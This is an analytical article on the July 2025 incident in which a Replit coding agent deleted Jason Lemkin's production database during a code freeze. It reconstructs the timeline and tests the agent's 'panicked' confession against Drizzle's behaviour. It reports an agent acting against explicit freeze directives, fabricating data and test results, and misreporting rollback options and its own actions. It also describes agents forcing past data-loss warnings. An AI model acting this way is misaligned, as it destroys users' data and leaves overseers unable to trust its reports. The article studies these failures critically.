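# The Replit agent that deleted a production database and said it "panicked"

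## What happened to the database in July 2025

In July 2025 an AI coding agent on the software platform Replit deleted the live database of a web application that the investor Jason Lemkin was building with it. Lemkin had declared a freeze and told the agent to change nothing. When he questioned it afterwards, the agent wrote in a series of messages that it had deleted the database because it "panicked", and news outlets in several countries repeated the word. The data was restored the next day.

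Those messages are self-reports, which are statements by a model about its own actions, reasons, abilities or states. A self-report about a past action may be accurate, or it may be post-hoc narration, which is an account of the action's causes composed afterward from the visible record and from what usually explains such actions. Telling the two apart in Lemkin's case depends a good deal on facts such as what the agent had access to, what instructions it was under and what else had gone wrong that week.

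### Lemkin, SaaStr and Replit

Lemkin founded SaaStr, which runs an online community and events for people starting "software as a service" businesses (companies that rent out software by subscription), according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). He also invests in such businesses. TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* describes him as lead seed-stage investor at SaaStr Fund, a venture capital firm in Palo Alto. Lemkin admits he is not a programmer, and he directed the project entirely by typing requests, according to Rebholz's *Replit's AI Agent Goes Rogue* (2025). That post, on a security vendor's blog, reconstructs the project day by day from Lemkin's posts on X.

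Amjad Masad, the designer Haya Odeh and Faris Masad started Replit in 2016, NDTV reports. Its first product was a website where beginners could run code in a browser without installing anything. Now the user types a sentence and an agent designs, writes, tests, deploys and hosts the application, according to Platformer's *Replit's CEO on building a company that can run itself*. The agent made the company grow quickly. Its revenue was $2.8 million in 2024, and investors valued it at $9 billion in March 2026. Lemkin's project took place early in that growth, when the agent was less than a year old.

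This way of working is usually called "vibe coding". Nolan (2025) explains in the Fortune article *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* that the user describes a goal in ordinary language and leaves most of the structure and implementation to the model. Masad told Platformer that he dislikes the term, though in 2025 Replit's website advertised "the safest place for vibe coding".

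A coding agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, so it can edit files and run commands as well as write text. The user types a request, and the model generates text that may include a command, such as one that runs a test or queries a database. Ordinary software on the platform executes the command and appends the output to the text so far. The model then generates again from the longer text, and the loop continues until it produces a message without a command. At each turn, the model works from the text it can read, called its context window. This contains the user's messages, any file of standing instructions, and the earlier commands and their outputs.

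A production database holds an application's live data. Keeping it separate from the copy that developers use while they build protects the live data from their mistakes. A code freeze is a period in which no changes to the software are allowed. A company can enforce one by withdrawing the permissions needed to make changes, or it can ask everyone to comply. A rollback restores a project, including its database, to an earlier saved state.

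### From 10 to 20 July

Lemkin began on 10 July, according to Rebholz's reconstruction, which is consistent with TechTarget's description of 13 July as the fourth day. He wanted a front end for a database of business contacts, and the first results delighted him. In a 12 July blog post quoted by The Register, he described building a prototype in a few hours. Within days he had run up $607.70 in charges on top of a $25 monthly plan and was calling Replit the most addictive app he had used since childhood.

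The trouble started well before the deletion. On 13 July, Rebholz writes, the app stopped working and Lemkin kept fixing the same faults. The agent had added invented people to the database and overwritten it without asking. More invented data turned up on 14 July, and on 15 July Lemkin began isolating each day's changes to try to preserve what already worked. On 16 July the agent admitted in its messages that it had filled in test results with fixed values instead of real data, and called its own conduct "lazy and deceptive". This first round of accusation and confession, worded in terms of human character, came two days before the more famous one.

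According to TechTarget, Lemkin was complaining by 17 July that the agent had been "lying and being deceptive all day". He wrote that it had covered up bugs with fake data and fake reports, and had misstated the result of a unit test, an automatic check on one small piece of a program. *Artificial intelligence*, an account from the German technology outlet heise, adds that one of these reports described almost all of the app's systems as working when they were not. In a video cited by The Register, Lemkin also mentioned a database of 4,000 fictional people, but the date is unclear.

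Lemkin told the agent to freeze the code, and when he returned to the project he found the records gone, according to the opening of Fast Company's interview with Masad, as reproduced in the blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. Rebholz writes that Lemkin worked late on 17 July and discovered in the small hours of 18 July that the database was empty. Lemkin first wrote that there would be "hell to pay" if Replit had deleted his database since his last session. His post announcing that Replit had gone "rogue" during a freeze is dated 18 July, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152* uses the same date. SaaStr's own account puts the loss at 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles.

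Sources differ on whether the deletion happened on Day 8 or Day 9. TechTarget says things went seriously wrong on Day 8, 17 July. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* puts the deletion on Day 9, and SaaStr also refers to nine days. If 10 July was Day 1, then 18 July was Day 9. Lemkin worked past midnight, so both labels probably refer to the same night. The Register's dates are about a day later than TechTarget's for the same posts, which time zones could explain. Nobody has published the hour at which the destructive command ran.

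After the deletion, the agent wrongly wrote that a rollback was impossible. On 19 July Lemkin reported that he had tried one and it had worked. Accounts differ on who restored the data. Nolan writes that Lemkin recovered it manually, and Gizmodo's *Replit's AI Agent Wipes Company's Codebase During Vibecoding Session* also reports that he retrieved it himself. SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025) reports that Replit confirmed the data was restored from a backup. These accounts are compatible if Lemkin used a restore function that Replit had built, as his own post suggests.

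He went back to work the same day, with less enthusiasm. On 20 July he tried and failed to impose another code freeze, and wrote that there was no way to enforce one in apps like Replit. He added that the agent broke the freeze again seconds after he posted this. He then found that Replit could not guarantee that running a unit test wouldn't delete a database. According to The Register, he concluded that the service was not ready for the non-technical customers it was trying to attract.

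Masad replied on X that day. He wrote that the agent "in development deleted data from the production database" and that this was "unacceptable and should never be possible". He promised separate databases for development and production, said that backups already allowed a one-click restore, and announced work on a mode that would let users plan with the agent without risking their code. He said he had contacted Lemkin and would refund him and conduct a postmortem, a technical investigation into what had happened. Gizmodo dates the apology to Monday, but the post reproduced by NDTV is dated Sunday 20 July.

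### What made the deletion possible

At the time of the incident, a Replit app had one database, which heise reports was used for preview, testing and production. SaaStr calls this the biggest problem it ran into. Thom's *Building Production-ready Apps with Automated Database Migrations on Replit* explains that Replit used a shared database to keep changes simple, since the published app could immediately use any change made during development, but acknowledges the risk. Customers could separate the databases, but had to do so by hand, a Replit spokesperson told The Cyber Express for *Replit AI Agent Deletes Codebase and Lies About It* (2025). This would have been routine for an experienced developer, but Lemkin lacked that experience, and SaaStr writes that it never occurred to the team that the preview and the live app might be using the same data.

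The agent could also write to that database. These facts explain much of why the data was lost. Developers and their coding agents clear, rebuild and refill test databases all the time. On an app with a separate development copy, a command that empties the tables destroys only dummy records. Lemkin's app had only the live records, so the same command destroyed those. Under these conditions, a routine operation could cause a disaster without any particular motive or state in the agent.

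The freeze offered no protection against this because it consisted only of written instructions, some in the chat and others in replit.md, a file that held the user's standing directives for the agent. According to heise, the file required the agent to show every proposed change and get explicit permission before making it. Such text enters the model's context window and makes a compliant continuation more likely, but it does not intercept commands. Replit had no component between the model's output and the database that checked whether a freeze was in force and refused to execute commands during one. SaaStr concluded that enforcing a true freeze was "simply impossible within Replit's architecture" and extended the complaint to vibe coding platforms in general.

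SaaStr counts eleven warnings from Lemkin in capital letters and links them to unauthorised code changes during freezes. The Register quotes him on the same eleven warnings in a passage about other errors, directly after mentioning the 4,000 fictional people, so it is unclear which prohibition he was repeating. Either way, the instruction repeatedly failed to stop the agent, which overwrote the database on 13 July, deleted the data on the night of 18 July, and changed code during a freeze on 20 July. A moment of panic on 18 July would not explain the other two episodes, but the agent had write access throughout, and nothing enforced the instruction.

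The shared database may have helped with the recovery. The Stack, which was openly unsympathetic to Lemkin, pointed out that Replit's quick-start documentation already described a rollback of the whole "development environment", including database changes as well as code. Because there was only one database, rolling back the development environment presumably restored the live data too.

How much was at stake is debatable. The Stack considered "production" rather a grand word for a quickly made pet project. heise reports that Lemkin himself said the deleted data were real but the app was a demo. The same article says he lost about 100 hours of work, while SaaStr gives a similar figure for the time he had spent building before the deletion. SaaStr's account seems more likely, since the records were recovered.

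### Which model was running

Replit's agent ran on Anthropic's Claude models, but the trade press is less clear on which model did what. The Stack reports that Lemkin's project used both Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. heise reports that by the time of the admissions he was using Sonnet 4 instead of Opus 4, "apparently" because of cost and performance. Both reports could be right if the project used the two models at different times or for different tasks. Neither outlet quotes Replit on this.

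A user of a platform that uses several models sees one agent, but the text in the context window can pass from one model to another without any visible break. One model may have issued the command that deleted the database, and another may have read the record afterwards and written the confession explaining why "I" had done it. Public evidence neither supports nor rules out this possibility, so findings about a specific Claude model apply only loosely to the Replit case.

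### Replit's fixes and Lemkin's return

HackerNoon's *AI Coding Assistants Learn Some Manners With Read-Only Mode* reports that Replit introduced separate development and production databases on the Monday after Masad's post. Replit first released the change as a test version for new apps and announced that all users would get it later. Its spokesperson made the strongest promise, telling The Cyber Express that the agent would be unable to modify production data "under any circumstance". The spokesperson said the key mitigation was sandboxing, or confining the agent to the development environment, and described the model's false statements as a separate and continuing struggle with prompts and reliable context.

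Masad blamed those false statements, in a remark quoted by TechTarget, on the agent's inability to read the relevant internal documentation, and wrote that the company had begun releasing a correction. SaaStr lists the missing documentation among its five core problems. Replit's *Doubling down on our commitment to secure vibe coding* presents improved access to documentation together with separated databases and checkpoints, which are automatic snapshots of a project's entire state. Missing documentation is a plausible explanation for the rollback error. A model with no description of a restore function in its context has to rely on general knowledge, and on many systems a deleted database can't be recovered.

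Replit later released the planning mode as Plan Mode and named the ordinary mode Build mode. According to PulseAugur's listing of Replit's announcement, users can discuss ideas, outline tasks and plan strategy in Plan Mode without the agent initiating changes to the codebase. With Plan Mode, Lemkin could have kept discussing the app during his freeze. SaaStr welcomed the idea but doubted that it amounted to a real freeze. That doubt seems fair, because a user who switches back to Build mode and types "change nothing" is again relying on the agent to follow a written instruction.

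The 2026 arrangement is stricter about data. Replit's *Development and production databases* describes two databases for every app. The agent's session uses the address of the development database, while the published app has a separate address for the production one. The agent can read production data through a read replica, a copy that accepts no changes. The customer can still edit live data by hand after switching on an editing option. When the customer publishes a new version, Replit's software applies structural changes from development, such as new or removed columns, to the production database. It first flags changes that could destroy data, offers a trial on a temporary copy, and waits for approval. An agent's bad decision about a table can therefore still affect live data, but only if a person approves the change after seeing a warning.

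Some older apps did not move to separate development and production databases right away. Replit's documentation still includes instructions for recognising a legacy setup in which the two share one database. Under the old system, a copied app could also keep using the original app's database. Replit shut down the shared legacy databases on 8 June 2026, nearly eleven months after Lemkin lost his records.

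Lemkin's attitude softened within days. On 18 July he wrote that he would never trust Replit again. Two days later he answered Masad's list of changes with "Mega improvements - love it!", according to SFist. Rebholz reports that he was still using Replit on 22 July. He told Nolan the episode was one of several "good, important steps on a journey", but maintained that such apps were not yet fit for many commercial uses. He also advised other users, in remarks quoted by The Cyber Express, to know exactly what data an agent can touch, because it will touch that data and nobody can predict what it will do.

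### What the public record consists of

Almost everything the public knows about the night of 18 July comes from Lemkin's posts and the screenshots he chose to attach. The Stack noted at the time that he had published neither his exact prompts nor the full sequence of events, and The Register and TechTarget were careful to write that the messages "appear" or "appeared" to be the agent's. There is no strong reason to suspect fabrication, since Replit's chief executive responded to the posts without disputing them. The screenshots are more likely to mislead through what they leave out, because a model's answer depends on the earlier messages in the conversation and a screenshot shows few of them.

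The AI Incident Database entry gathers five news reports, but they rest largely on the same thread, so they add less independent evidence than their number suggests. The database's editors therefore write that the agent "reportedly" deleted the data. An automatic classifier filed the entry under lack of capability or robustness and marked it unintentional. These labels are based on the wording of the reports, not on an examination of the system.

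Replit's statements, the other source, confirm that the agent deleted data from the production database, that development and production had not been separate, that a restore was available and that the agent had lacked the relevant documentation. The company's confirmation of the deletion is useful because Lemkin later cast doubt on it. He told Nolan that with hindsight he would not have relied on the agent "when it told me it deleted the database", and would have challenged the claim and found it wrong. He may have meant only that the loss was reversible, and Masad's post leaves little doubt that a deletion took place.

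Replit has not publicly described what the agent did step by step. On 20 July, Masad promised a postmortem to "determine exactly what happened", but searches turn up no published version. The company's later posts on the subject announce features. Fast Company opens its interview with Masad, which has "what really happened" in the headline, by saying that there was no catastrophic software failure and that Replit recovered the data. Neither Replit nor Lemkin has released a log of the session, which would show the commands the agent ran, their order, the output that came back before each one, and any reasoning text the model generated.

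## What the agent wrote, and which of its claims can be checked

Without a session log, the only sources for the order of the agent's messages are Lemkin's posts and reporters' transcriptions of his screenshots. 80 Level's *AI Coding Tool Deletes Months of Work for Developer* has the fullest transcription. Most outlets quoted the agent's answers without Lemkin's questions, though some of the answers read differently with the questions included.

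### The messages in order

In the first message that Lemkin posted, the agent admitted nothing. It wrote that the system had worked when he last logged in but that "now the database appears empty", and it inferred that "something happened between then and now that cleared the data". The question that prompted this message is missing. *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* (Athrappully, 2025) quotes a post in which Lemkin wrote that he caught the trouble when batch processing failed and he "pushed Replit to explain why". But he also complained about false test results in that post, and he may have meant those.

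By the next message he had evidently objected to something, since Hackaday quotes the agent as writing "I understand you're not okay with me making database changes without permission". The agent then quoted the directives in replit.md that it had broken.

The agent then wrote that it had made "a catastrophic error in judgment" and said, "I ran npm run db:push without your permission because I panicked". In the same message, it said it had panicked because it saw that the database appeared empty, and had thought the command would be "safe" because Drizzle, the project's database tool, had reported "No changes detected". The other published messages don't seem to name a command.

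Tom's Hardware quotes Lemkin's next question: "So you deleted our entire database without permission during a code and action freeze?" The agent answered yes and listed its violations. The "yes" adds little, because Lemkin had already included the deletion, the lack of permission and the freeze in his question.

When Lemkin asked why, the agent gave the list that made the incident famous. *AI Coding Tool Deleted Entire Live Database During Code Freeze* (Kicevski, 2025) reproduces it. The agent said it had seen empty database queries, "panicked instead of thinking", ignored the directives, run a destructive command without asking, and destroyed months of work in seconds. According to Runtime's *The dark side of the AI coding boom*, when Lemkin asked what had gone wrong, the agent also wrote that he had documented several code freezes and told it always to ask permission, "And I ignored all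 of it." 80 Level's transcription includes the agent's description of his reaction at the time: "You immediately said 'No' 'Stop' 'You didn't even ask'." The agent added that it was too late by then.

Lemkin also asked whether the damage could be undone. Kicevski reports that the agent said no and wrote that it had dropped all the production tables and replaced them with empty ones. The Register quotes Lemkin's own paraphrase of the answer, in which the agent claimed to have "destroyed all database versions". Kicevski's wording may not be exact, since the article also quotes the agent on a "business-very important system failure", presumably a garbled "business-critical".

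At some point that night, Lemkin asked the agent to rate how severe its actions were on a 100-point scale, and it answered 95. Nothing in the reports shows what would have earned 100 or how the agent arrived at 95. If the agent had already written that the data was gone for good, the score was also based on that false claim.

The agent wrote its apology letter before it confessed to deleting the database, though retellings often treat the two as one confession. Tom's Hardware places the letter on Day 8 of the project, before Lemkin found the database empty, and Athrappully connects it with the fake data and false reports of 17 July. Lemkin asked for the letter, and the agent wrote it and, by Athrappully's account, sent it to the Replit team. Lemkin complained that it was "full of half truths" and "hid the worst facts". The letter is therefore not evidence of what happened to the database,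 but it does show that Lemkin was already getting the agent to apologise before the deletion.

### Sorting the claims

When the agent repeated one of Lemkin's instructions or the output of a recent command, it could usually copy the words from its context window. It had no such text to copy when it said it had panicked. The table sorts the main claims by what evidence exists outside the agent's own messages.

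| What the agent claimed | Verdict | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| It broke a directive in replit.md | Supported | Lemkin had declared a freeze, and he posted the agent's quotation from the file without correcting it |
| It deleted live data | Supported | Masad confirmed this on 20 July |
| It ran `npm run db:push` | Uncheckable | Only the agent named the command |
| That command destroyed the data | Uncheckable, and doubtful | "No changes detected" points the other way |
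| The database held 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies | Weakly supported | Lemkin's company repeats both figures |
| Nobody could roll the database back | Contradicted | Lemkin did so by 19 July |
| It had destroyed all versions of the database | Contradicted | The rollback needed an earlier version |
| It had destroyed months of work | Contradicted for the app, possible for the records | The project was about nine days old |
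| The severity was 95 out of 100 | Uncheckable | The scale had no definition |
| It panicked | Uncheckable | No published record bears on its internal state |

The record counts are less well supported than their precision suggests. SaaStr gives the same two numbers as the agent, including the odd plus sign in "1,196+", so the company probably copied them from the screenshots. But Lemkin had his data back by the time the company published its account, so he could have counted the records, and he didn't correct the figures. It's harder to know how many of the records were real. Lemkin says the deleted data were real, but the agent had also created a database of fictional people at some point in the project.

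The agent's phrase "months of work" cannot describe the app. In a post published by SaaStr on 12 July, Lemkin wrote that he was two and a half days and $200 into the project and perhaps 5 to 10 per cent of the way to a finished product. The phrase could instead refer to the contacts, which SaaStr may have spent months collecting. Slashdot's *Replit Wiped Production Database, Faked Data to Cover Bugs, SaaStr Founder Says* takes it that way and describes the lost records as "months of authentic SaaStr data curation". But the agent also used the word "authentic"; Athrappully quotes it on the loss of Lemkin's "authentic SaaStr professional network". Slashdot's phrase may therefore come from another screenshot of the agent's messages, in which case it would not be independent support for the claim.

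The rollback claim was false when the agent made it, and had been for about two months. *Replit App History* (Soto, 2025) describes a feature that Replit launched in May 2025 with Neon, its database supplier. The feature's checkpoints covered the data as well as the code, and a user could preview an old version before restoring it. Neon kept a record of all changes to the data, typically for seven days. The agent's claim would be closer to the truth now. According to Replit's 2026 documentation, a rollback leaves the database alone unless the user selects an extra option, and production data needs a separate restore procedure.

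Masad's explanation, that the agent had no access to the internal documentation, accounts well enough for the agent's statement that rollbacks didn't cover databases. It doesn't explain as well why the agent said it had destroyed every version, which was a false claim about its own actions. The old versions were still in Neon's history, and Lemkin restored one of them. People reasonably tend to believe an admission that makes the speaker look worse, because few people confess to things they didn't do. The agent did confess to something it hadn't done, so its readiness to blame itself is poor evidence for the rest of what it wrote.

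The claim of panic is also doubtful because the agent gave two accounts of the same moment. In the message about `db:push`, it said the command had seemed safe because Drizzle had reported no changes. In the later list, it said it had "panicked instead of thinking". A flustered person might say both and mean something coherent, but taken literally, the later account denies the thinking that the earlier one describes. The later account is shorter and more dramatic, and nothing in the published exchange suggests that the agent had learned anything new in between.

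### What a schema push does

Readers can partly check the command in the confession against the software itself. `npm run` starts a script that a project stores under a short name, and projects that use Drizzle often use the name `db:push` for Drizzle's push command. Nobody has published the script from Lemkin's project, so its exact options are unknown.

Drizzle is a library that TypeScript programs use to work with a database. The developer writes a schema, which is code that lists the tables, their columns and the type of value each column holds. The schema contains no records. A push makes the database's structure match the schema. According to Drizzle's documentation, the tool takes a snapshot of the schema files, inspects the structure of the database, works out the differences, and then writes and runs commands in the database language SQL to remove them. If a developer adds a phone-number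 column to the schema file and pushes, the column appears in the database straight away. The documentation recommends pushing for rapid prototyping, but adds that some teams also use it on production applications.

A push can destroy data because the tool changes the database to match the schema files. If a table exists in the database but not in the files, the tool will propose to drop the table and its data. A user who posted *Issue with Drizzle ORM and drizzle-kit push with Tembo Cloud PostgreSQL* found a push about to delete two tables of server statistics, one of them with 109 rows. Changes to columns can also destroy data. ORESoftware, in *drizzle ORM command results in truncating table*, reproduces the SQL from a Drizzle migration that wiped a table of skills and included a new data type for one column. The tool can also propose destructive changes that aren't needed. Abraham, in *push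 not detecting existing constraint and then failing with error*, reports that a push offered to empty a table of 29 rows to add a uniqueness rule the table already had.

Drizzle has a safeguard against this. Supermodel Tools' *pgSuggestions()* reproduces the part of the source code that checks for data loss in Postgres, the type of database that Replit's agent sets up. Before dropping a table or a column, the code counts the rows in the table. If the table isn't empty, the tool lists what the user is about to lose, warns in capital letters that the action cannot be reverted, and waits for an answer, with "No, abort" as the first choice. A developer can turn off this question with the force option, which automatically accepts every data-loss statement. Mintlify's reference page for the tool advises caution with the option for that reason.

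Lemkin's tables held about 2,400 records, if the agent's counts are right. A push that was about to drop them should have stopped at the warning. To get past it, the script had to include the force option, the agent had to add it, or something had to answer "yes". The agent mentioned none of these in the published messages, though it readily blamed itself for other things.

That doesn't rule them out. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, argues that coding agents routinely bypass such warnings to get a command to finish without an error, and that some tools name the bypass option in the error text. Madden writes for Prisma, which makes a competing database tool and so has a product to promote. The Replit deletion is the article's first example of an agent wiping a database, and the article later lists a forced Drizzle push among the dangerous commands.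 But the Register report it links to does not identify any command.

The message "No changes detected" is harder to reconcile with the confession. Supermodel Tools' *pgPush()* has the code that prints it. The tool compares the schema files with the database and makes a list of SQL statements. If the list is empty, it prints "No changes detected" and runs nothing, so a push that ends with that message did not change the database.

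The message also gives some information about the state of the tables. A push compares only structure, so it treats an empty table the same as a full one if the columns match. If the tables had been missing, the tool would have written statements to create them. So, assuming Drizzle was connected to the right database, the tables existed with the right columns when it printed the message, though they may have been empty.

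The timing in the agent's explanation is also a problem. The agent cited "No changes detected" as its reason for expecting the command to be safe, but a push prints that message when it has finished comparing, so the agent could read it only after running the command. The agent may have run a push twice and relied on the first result, but then the second push should also have found nothing to do, unless something changed the schema or the tables in between. It may have been loosely quoting another Drizzle command. Or it may have written the explanation afterwards, with the output already in front of it, and moved that output to a point before the command, which would be a small, concrete instance of post-hoc narration.

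### How the tables could have become empty

The agent wrote that it panicked because the database was empty, and that it then deleted the database's contents. An empty database has no contents to delete, so at least one part of this account must be wrong or incomplete.

The simplest way to make the agent's account consistent is to suppose that the data was already gone before the push. An earlier command would have cleared the tables, and the agent would later have queried them, got nothing back, and run a push that changed nothing because the columns still matched. The earlier command could have been almost anything a coding agent runs on a test database. Lemkin found on 20 July that Replit could not guarantee a unit test would leave the database intact. In a forum thread titled *LOL, "I have some concerning news about your existing data"... Database gone*, another Replit user described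 a similar case, in which the agent reported finding every data table empty and attributed the loss to an earlier database migration.

This sequence fits the agent's first message, in which the database was already empty and the cause unknown. It also fits the line about Lemkin immediately saying "No" and "Stop". If he was there to object when the agent ran the push, the agent ran it after he had returned to find his records missing. On this reading, the agent confessed to the wrong command. It would also have been honest in its first message about what it could see, unless it left out an earlier destructive command that was still in its context window. Lemkin accused the agent of hiding the deletion, but that accusation can't be checked without the transcript.

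Alternatively, the push may have destroyed the records. The schema files and the database would have had to differ, and the agent would have had to get past the data-loss warning. "No changes detected" would then have come from some other run. The agent's statement that it had dropped the tables and replaced them with empty ones fits this version better than a push that did nothing. But the statement is less credible because it came in the same answer as the false claim about the rollback. And if the tables became empty only because of the push, the agent could not have panicked at seeing them empty beforehand.

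A third possible sequence keeps the agent's order of events. In this version, the records were still there, but the queries failed to find them, perhaps because they named the wrong table, used a filter that matched nothing or went to a different database. The agent assumed the database was empty and ran a push, which wiped the data. This still doesn't explain how the push got past the warning or what else produced "No changes detected". The agent's phrase "empty database queries" fits this sequence because it can mean that the queries returned nothing, even if the tables contained records.

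When Lemkin later spoke to Fortune, he still seemed to think the records had gone missing, and to regret believing they were gone for good. He said he should have challenged the agent when it told him it had deleted the database, which might even suggest that nothing was deleted. But in the same answer he said that, had he known better, "the same things would have happened".

Masad confirmed a deletion but did not name a command, so his post doesn't show which of the other sequences occurred. As the digest site Briefly summarises it, Fast Company's interview with him, *Replit CEO*, restates the agent's admission, including the panic and the "catastrophic error in judgment", but gives no command or order of events. The opening that *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* reproduces describes the agent erasing "all the records in the database", which could mean dropped tables, emptied tables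 or deleted rows.

Of these possibilities, an earlier loss followed by a harmless push explains the most fragments with the fewest extra assumptions. It depends on the agent having quoted Drizzle accurately and on the reported order of the messages. But a model is more reliable when copying three words of program output than when describing its motives, and "No changes detected" is the tool's exact wording. If this is what happened, even a sincere report of panic would explain only the harmless push and not whatever emptied the tables.

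### Records that would decide it

The best evidence would be the session transcript, with the time and output of each command. It would show whether the agent queried the tables before or after the push, what the push printed, and whether anything earlier had deleted records. The stored script that `db:push` runs would show whether the force option was on. Replit presumably had both the transcript and the script.

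A database's own statistics can help show how its data was lost. Wisp's *How to Forensically Investigate a Database Wipe*, from July 2026, describes how the software company worked out what had emptied its Postgres database. Postgres counts the rows that programs delete from each table. A mass deletion makes that count high, whereas dropping a table and creating it again resets the count to zero. Postgres also stores an estimate of each table's size, which is minus one for a new table. Wisp's tables had size estimates of minus one and almost no recorded deletions, so something had dropped and recreated them.

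The company then searched the saved transcripts of its coding agent, Claude Code, and found the responsible command, timestamped 14:32:39. The first new user account in the emptied database appeared 72 seconds later, which confirmed the match. Just before the command, the agent had written that it would make "Read-only checks only", and just afterwards it wrote that production was completely healthy. Wisp advises reading the transcript rather than asking the agent, which "will construct a plausible narrative".

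The same checks on Lemkin's database would have narrowed down the possible causes of the data loss. A high count of deleted rows would have suggested an ordinary deletion, perhaps by a test or clean-up script, rather than a push that dropped tables. New tables would have supported the agent's claim that it had replaced the old ones. A truncation, which empties a table in one step, would have been harder to identify because Postgres does not add the lost rows to its count of deletions.

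Neon's database history offered a more direct way to check. Soto explains that Replit could open a copy of a project's database as it stood at any moment the history still covered. An engineer could have opened copies from successive points on the night of 17 to 18 July, found the minute when the records disappeared, and looked up what the agent was running then. Asking the agent again would have been less useful, because a rollback also returned its memory to its state at the checkpoint. Under the usual seven-day limit, that night's history would have expired around 25 July, five days after Masad promised a postmortem, unless someone at Replit had saved a copy.

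## How news reports used the word "panicked"

The first news reports appeared by 21 July, the day after Masad promised a postmortem. Reporters could quote what the agent had written about its reasons, but they could not check it. Many printed the word "panicked", though they differed in how far they presented it as true.

### Fifteen reports compared

The table groups fifteen reports from July and August 2025 by what they did with the word. The reports were chosen as illustrations, so the number in each group doesn't show how common that treatment was. Two are for general readers: BGR's *AI 'Vibe Coding' Agent Deleted An Entire Database Because It Panicked* and, on the site Futurism, Landymore's *AI-Powered Coding Assistant Deletes Company Database, Says Restoring It Is Impossible*. Another two come from trade sites for IT and security workers: Red Hot Cyber's *AI assistants lie! After generating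 errors* (2025) and ITPro's *The Replit vibe coding incident gives us a glimpse*.

| Treatment | Report | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| States it as fact | BGR | Headline: "Because It Panicked" |
| States it as fact | SFist | Headline: "AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data" |
| Offers it as the explanation | Landymore | "Explaining what happened", followed by the quotation |
| Reports an admission | Fortune | "admitted to" three things, one of them "panicking" |
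| Reports an admission | Gizmodo | "admitted to having 'panicked'" |
| Reports an admission | Kicevski | Headline: "Then Admitted It Panicked" |
| Reports an admission | NDTV | "acknowledged the mistake, adding it got panicked" |
| Quotes it | Tom's Hardware | "panicked", in quotation marks |
| Quotes it | heise | The agent's sentence, credited to Lemkin's screenshots |
| Quotes it | Red Hot Cyber | Headline: "I was panicking" |
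| Calls it a claim | The Stack | "claiming it 'panicked'" |
| Leaves it out | The Register, ITPro, Athrappully, AI Incident Database | None |

BGR and SFist stated as fact that the agent panicked only in their headlines, and attributed the panic to the agent in the articles themselves. Headlines leave little room for attribution, though Kicevski's included it with the word "Admitted". The rest of BGR's article does little to correct its headline. BGR argues that the deletion was more than a glitch because the agent had ignored instructions, and connects the behaviour with recent reports of AI "lashing out when threatened".

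Fortune lists three admissions by the agent: running unauthorised commands, panicking in response to empty queries and violating explicit instructions. A reporter who writes that someone "admitted" panicking more or less accepts that they panicked, whereas "claimed" leaves the question open. Only the first and third admissions have any support outside the agent's messages, but Fortune treats the second the same way. It was more careful about the rollback, writing that the agent "appeared to mislead" Lemkin and reporting his view that it had either made up the answer or not known about the recovery options. Lemkin had tested the rollback claim by then and found it false, which gave the reporter a reason to hedge, but nobody could test whether the agent had panicked.

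Gizmodo put "panicked" in quotation marks, but its next sentence, which begins "This led Replit to run an unauthorized command", has no attribution. "This" could refer to the panic or to the apparently empty database. Either way, the reporter presents the agent's doubtful order of events as fact.

Quotation marks around "panicked" can mean that the word is the agent's or that the writer doubts it. Tom's Hardware used them in a section heading about the day "the AI agent 'panicked'", and readers have to guess which it meant. heise avoided this ambiguity by quoting the whole sentence about `db:push`, which makes it clear that the word "because" is the agent's.

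Red Hot Cyber's report shows that quoting the agent may not stop readers from taking its words literally. The article quotes the agent as saying "I was panicking," which doesn't match the wording in the other reports and may be a product of translation. The article then adds, "This isn't a metaphor; it's the literal formulation of the answer." The agent did use the word, but a hurried reader could easily take "This isn't a metaphor" to mean that the panic was literal. The same article explains that an AI can give a logical but incorrect explanation of its own actions, which it calls confabulation. It introduces the idea when discussing a Google coding tool that had lost another user's files, and doesn't apply it to the Replit agent's claim of panic.

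The Stack's use of "claiming" is the most exact of these treatments. Readers didn't need the word "panicked" to follow events in the four reports that omitted it, but those reports still used some human terms. In its headline, The Register described the service as telling "fibs galore". Athrappully's headline described the platform as deleting a database and then denying it, although the article quotes the agent admitting it.

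### The invented people and the eleven warnings

Many retellings moved two of Lemkin's complaints to the night of the deletion. He said that the agent had made up a database of 4,000 people, and that he had told it eleven times, in capital letters, not to do something.

Leo's Lightbulbs, a newsletter, says the agent wiped the database and then "tried to hide the damage by inventing about 4,000 fake user accounts". SFist attributes a similar story to Lemkin, in which the agent used fabricated reports and user data for the cover-up. *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data*, an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, also says the agent fabricated data "to cover up the error".

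The evidence is against the claim that the agent invented 4,000 people to hide the deletion. Gizmodo reports that the fictional people existed by day four of the project, and Rebholz's reconstruction dates them to 13 and 14 July, several days before the deletion. Lemkin also came back to a database that the agent itself described as empty, which it would not have been if the agent had filled it with fictional people to hide the loss.

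The figure of 4,000 comes from a video that Lemkin posted on LinkedIn. The Economic Times' *AI goes rogue* (2025) and Cybernews' *AI coding tool wipes production database, fabricates 4,000 users* (2025) both report him saying in it that he had been vibe coding for 80 hours, that the AI had lied to him all weekend, and that it "finally admitted it lied on purpose". He said almost the same on a podcast, and SaaStr's write-up of the episode includes all three details. The episode's page, 20VC's *Windsurf x Google x Cognition* (2025), is dated 17 July, the day before Lemkin announced the deletion. The video was therefore probably a clip from the podcast or recorded at about the same time, which would make the weekend 12 and 13 July.

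SaaStr's write-up complicates this dating because it also mentions, in a parenthesis, that the AI "lied" and deleted Lemkin's entire database. This may refer to the overwriting on 13 July, or SaaStr may have written up the episode after 18 July. If the AI had already deleted the whole database once, a moment of panic would be an even poorer explanation for the later deletion, but the parenthesis is weak evidence that it had.

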